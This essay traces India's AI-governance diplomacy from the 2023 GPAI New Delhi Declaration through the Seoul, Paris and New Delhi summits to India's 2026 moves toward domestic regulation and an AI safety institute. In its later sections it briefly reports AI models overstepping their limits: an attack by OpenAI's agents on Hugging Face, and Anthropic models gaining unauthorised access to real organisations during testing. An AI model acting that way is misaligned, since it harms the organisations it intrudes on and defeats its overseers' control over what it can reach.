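In July 2024, during India's term, GPAI's members agreed in New Delhi to join forces with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The partnership then had 44 countries, and GPAI (2024) hoped to attract developing economies that were committed to the OECD's recommendation on AI. It was still meeting in February 2026, when ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired its council in New Delhi, according to the *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). GPAI is thus a fair example of the sustained institution Chandrasekhar had asked for, but it is hardly open to all nations. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, treats it as a framework among like-minded democracies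 and notes that it has excluded China.

### What the GPAI ministers adopted in New Delhi

GPAI's ministers approved their declaration on 13 December 2023. The partnership then had 29 members, including Argentina and Brazil as well as the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration*. The ministers pledged to keep working towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI within their own jurisdictions, through regulations, standards or other means. Their list of concerns, which was close to Chandrasekhar's, included misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, misuse of intellectual property and personal data, and threats to human rights and democratic values, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

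India's most distinctive gain was support for a programme it called "collaborative AI". As GPAI's lead chair, India would promote projects that gave researchers fairer access to computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. The ministers backed that intention but committed no funds. They also made sustainable agriculture a new GPAI priority, which suited India because of its very large farming population.

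The declaration refers to "low and middle-income countries" and never uses the term "Global South". The ministers promised to seek more members among these countries, on the basis of "shared values". Chandrasekhar summarized this point fairly, but he overstated the agreement when he told reporters that all the countries had decided AI should not be left to one or two of them, because the text contains no such decision.

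The day before, Modi called for a global framework for the ethical use of AI, with protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools", and asked governments to complete it by a fixed deadline. The ministers did not adopt the framework or set a deadline.

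## India's position at later AI summits, 2024 to 2026

Like Modi, Chandrasekhar wanted a deadline. On 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit, he told reporters in New Delhi that governments would work urgently and that by the South Korean summit the next year "we will have the global framework in place", according to an IANS report published by The Morung Express. He expected the GPAI meeting in December to do preparatory work for the framework.

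### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced two government texts, neither of which China joined. Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, which promised cooperation so that countries' separate systems for governing AI could work together. Its signatories were the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley, so India again did not sign. India joined 26 other countries and the EU in the second text, a ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity.

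Chandrasekhar's forecast was therefore wrong. The Seoul Declaration was not global and India had not signed it, though it could loosely be called a framework.

The most concrete promises at Seoul came from companies, which agreed to set risk thresholds and test frontier models before release. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits. In the Carnegie India podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he called these promises a good start but said they left open which tests companies would run, how much outsiders would be involved, and what companies would report to whom. The promises were also voluntary, so they fell short of the legal accountability Chandrasekhar had asked for.

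### Paris, February 2025

India had a much larger part in the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which Modi co-chaired with President Macron. France had moved the emphasis from catastrophic risk to innovation and economic opportunity, and Modi called for access to AI for everyone, especially in the Global South. India, China, France and 55 other countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, but also to narrow the digital divide, benefit workers and avoid concentrating the market in a few hands.

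The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government objected that the text did not go far enough in defining global governance or addressing national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. India belonged to a coalition that was twice the size of Bletchley's and included China, but not the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. Such a coalition can agree on standards for frontier developers but has little means of enforcing them.

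India also backed Current AI, a foundation for public datasets and open-source tools, which France launched at the summit with a $400 million endowment. This was some progress on access, since at GPAI India had won support for "collaborative AI" but no money for it.

### The New Delhi summit and its declaration

India hosted the next meeting, the India AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country. MeitY organised it around people, planet and progress, with seven working themes. The summit was also a trade fair with more than 300 exhibitors, and Indian developers launched new language models there.

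In *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, published on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA, Modi asked the other leaders to put the priorities of the Global South at the centre of AI governance. He said India had 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for its national AI programme and would add 24,000 within six months. In 2023 Chandrasekhar had presented AI as a boost to India's own digital economy. By 2026 the Indian government was presenting growth through AI as a goal for the whole world, and it has strengthened this theme of Chandrasekhar's speech more than any other.

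The declaration itself, of which the Indian embassy in Serbia has posted the full text (Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026)), commits its signatories to very little. Under each theme they acknowledge an initiative that countries or institutions may join if they wish:

| Theme | Initiative | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
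| Growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses across regions | "take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and best practices | "recognize" |
| Science | International network of AI research institutions | "take note" |
| Social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note" |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development | "take note" |
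| Resilience and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" and "take note" |

The text is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It comes closest to an obligation in a closing sentence, where the signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

The passage on safety is two short paragraphs. The signatories say it is still important to understand AI's "potential security aspects", and they recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety" or "accountability", and it does not mention frontier AI, deepfakes or misinformation. The omission of deepfakes and misinformation is more surprising because they were India's main concern at Bletchley.

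India dropped the first theme of the 2023 speech from its summit text. Chandrasekhar had said that self-regulation had run its course, but India was now asking the world to recognise voluntary measures led by industry. In his own remarks, Modi made several points that did not reach the declaration. He came somewhat closer to the old position when he called for AI platforms to adopt a "glass-box" approach, in which others can see and verify their safety rules, and said this would ensure accountability. But he presented it as a suggestion for ethical conduct and named no law or inspector. He also raised a danger missing from the reports of Chandrasekhar's speech, the thought experiment of a machine that uses up the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips, and said that humans must give AI clear values and direction.

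AI companies separately made voluntary pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

### How many countries endorsed it

The published totals differ because countries kept joining. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The embassy's list has 87 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a United Nations fund for farming in poor countries. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Since the embassy's list already includes Bangladesh, the final figure should be 89 countries and two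 organisations. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so about a quarter did not endorse the declaration.

The New Delhi text was still a diplomatic success. Bletchley had 28 countries and Paris had 58. Only three African countries signed at Bletchley, compared with twelve on the embassy's list for New Delhi. The United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi, a year after refusing to sign in Paris. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, an assessment for the Indian think tank Takshashila, Sharma (2026) points out that Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed the text, but also observes that such broad agreement generally involves "incessant dilution of language". That dilution probably helped secure the American signature, because the New Delhi text has nothing like the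 Paris passage on market concentration and repeatedly states that governments need not do anything.

The New Delhi summit brought many nations together but produced hardly any rules. Chandrasekhar had wanted a coalition of nations to drive the institutions that regulate technology, but the summit's declaration creates no such institution.

### Did the summits lose sight of safety?

The harshest criticism came from the Brookings Institution. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) describe the New Delhi summit as a continuation of Paris, with "a clear move away from governance and safety" towards innovation and national champions. They welcome its openness to the public and its 600,000 recorded participants, against about 100 at Bletchley, but argue that companies controlled the conversation. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser,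 who said that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. Nelson was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit's dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

Alanoca and Okolo do not want to return to Bletchley's approach, which they think also never made solidarity or AI's effects on society central. They complain that when nobody present can contradict the companies, words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" come to mean whatever suits the companies. A government that builds public services on a closed system it cannot audit is not sovereign in any useful sense, even if its summit declares otherwise.

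Cuéllar defends the turn towards benefits. He argues that people who see a technology as somebody else's business opportunity have little reason to help govern it, so a global conversation about risk has to take seriously what each country hopes to gain. In New Delhi he heard students, founders and local officials asking about jobs, crop yields and public services. According to the podcast notes, attention to benefits is a necessary part of building a safety agenda "that the rest of the world can actually be part of".

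This is a good argument about who will take part, and the list of signatories supports it, but it is weaker on what happens next. Cuéllar concedes that no arrangement yet ensures that developers test every dangerous frontier model before release, and he thinks governments still do not take loss of control seriously enough. The declaration offers only the Trusted AI Commons as a way to turn wider participation into action on such risks. Shared benchmarks could help a country without its own testing body to check a model, but only if it has people who can use them and the developer gives those people access to the model.

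Indian officials talked more about frontier risks later in 2026, but the summit does not seem to have been the cause. In October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

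### Geneva, BRICS and the right to choose

On 7 July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke for India at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that he said governance must rest on human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. He credited these principles to the New Delhi summit, although its declaration mentions none of the three. He described India's national AI governance guidelines as a policy of inclusive growth "without stifling innovation". Chandrasekhar's emphasis was nearly the opposite when he warned about innovation getting ahead of regulation.

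Singh was firmer about who should decide. He said the discussion had to take place at the United Nations, and that the Global South could not take part meaningfully until it closed its gaps in capacity. In 2023 Chandrasekhar had looked to GPAI, a group of mostly like-minded democracies. By choosing the UN, India extended the idea of involving many nations to include every country, but this made agreement harder.

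Ten weeks later New Delhi hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Russia. According to MK's opinion article *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), the summit's declaration called for access to AI, safety, security and international cooperation, particularly for the Global South. The declaration recognised that AI carried risks but proposed no restraint on frontier AI development.

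The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that India believed in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", meaning the models it develops and how it uses them (Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026)). At another meeting in New York, he spoke about AI's security risks, including its use for reconnaissance and for mapping weaknesses in ships and ports (Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026)).

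A national right to choose is in some tension with rules that many nations write together, because common rules limit each nation's choices. The two are compatible if India means only that no outsider should impose rules on it, which is what Shrivastava seemed to mean on 7 October. Presidents Trump and Xi had just agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and Shrivastava objected that India and other countries had to be part of the consultation that would lead to regulations. Chandrasekhar had made almost exactly the same complaint about "one or two countries", but Shrivastava named the countries.

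### Should India back a slowdown?

By September 2026, according to MK, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up, with support from fellow AI company leaders Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The article argues that India should have used BRICS to press for a temporary and verifiable pause. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree in advance on which abilities trigger more testing or a halt. As evidence that the danger already exists, the article cites a review of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations.

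A pause in AI development could preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies, which gives Indian governments an obvious reason to hesitate. MK therefore wants India to demand wider access to computing power and support for local-language systems in return for backing a pause. The analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought a slowdown less pressing for India than spreading the technology and managing its consequences, since India is not yet building the most advanced systems.

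But a country that builds no frontier models would give up little immediately if others stopped improving theirs, and its people could keep adopting existing models. India would lose the better and cheaper models of later years, and perhaps some goodwill with the companies investing there. Whether that loss is too great depends on how likely one thinks a serious accident is, and the incidents of 2026 make it harder to treat the chance as remote. The Indian government appears not to have endorsed a pause.

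### An institute without a formal constitution

India announced an AI safety institute in 2025, yet on 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. This was because the institute existed as a plan and a set of projects but not yet as a properly established body. Six days after the article, Shrivastava said that 13 projects were in place under the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, and that the mission intended to add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute. In April, Cuéllar had contrasted "some early efforts" in India with Britain's first-rate institute.

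Projects can produce useful research, but an institute needs staff, a mandate and agreements with developers before it can examine an unreleased model. At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that the world's most populous country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This lack of testing work weakens India's claim to help make the rules. Its officials can fairly demand to take part in discussions about how to test frontier models, but without their own testers they would have to rely on what other governments and the companies tell them. The Hindustan Times article warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

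### The return of regulation

India returned to legal accountability in October 2026, through domestic policy rather than a summit. Vaishnaw had told Parliament in 2023 that the government was not considering a law on AI, but on 8 October he said the time had come to regulate it, with safety as the priority and deepfakes a key focus, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for a "techno-legal" framework, presumably a mix of legal duties and technical tools (Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026)). The following week Jaishankar also called for regulation and guardrails, and said AI was hard to compare even with nuclear technology because it would affect so many people, according to Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026).

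Chandrasekhar's case had also centred on deepfakes, so Vaishnaw was in substance returning to user harm. Industry experts wanted the framework to suit India's many languages and its strength in applications, rather than copy an American agreement (Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026)). Such rules would probably do most to reduce harm from finished products and least to prevent accidents during development abroad.

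Jaishankar gave more attention to national strength in a speech in New Delhi on 3 December. He described the world as an "unstable equilibrium" in which technology spreads too fast for any country to control, and cited the Houthis' use of AI as an example of how weaker groups can make up for a lack of resources. According to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), he said there was no "Sputnik moment" now. Donelan had used the same phrase at Bletchley to say that there had been one. Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) reports that he called for India to build stronger capabilities and trusted partnerships. Such partnerships are a narrower idea than the universal forum Singh had praised in July, and closer to the 2023 idea of working with like-minded countries.

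By 6 December, the consultation paper was almost a month late. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that day that the ministry attributed the delay to changes in advanced models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Such rapid changes may justify rewriting the paper. But the models will keep changing, and if the ministry waits for them to settle, it will let innovation get ahead of regulation, as Chandrasekhar, its former junior minister, described.
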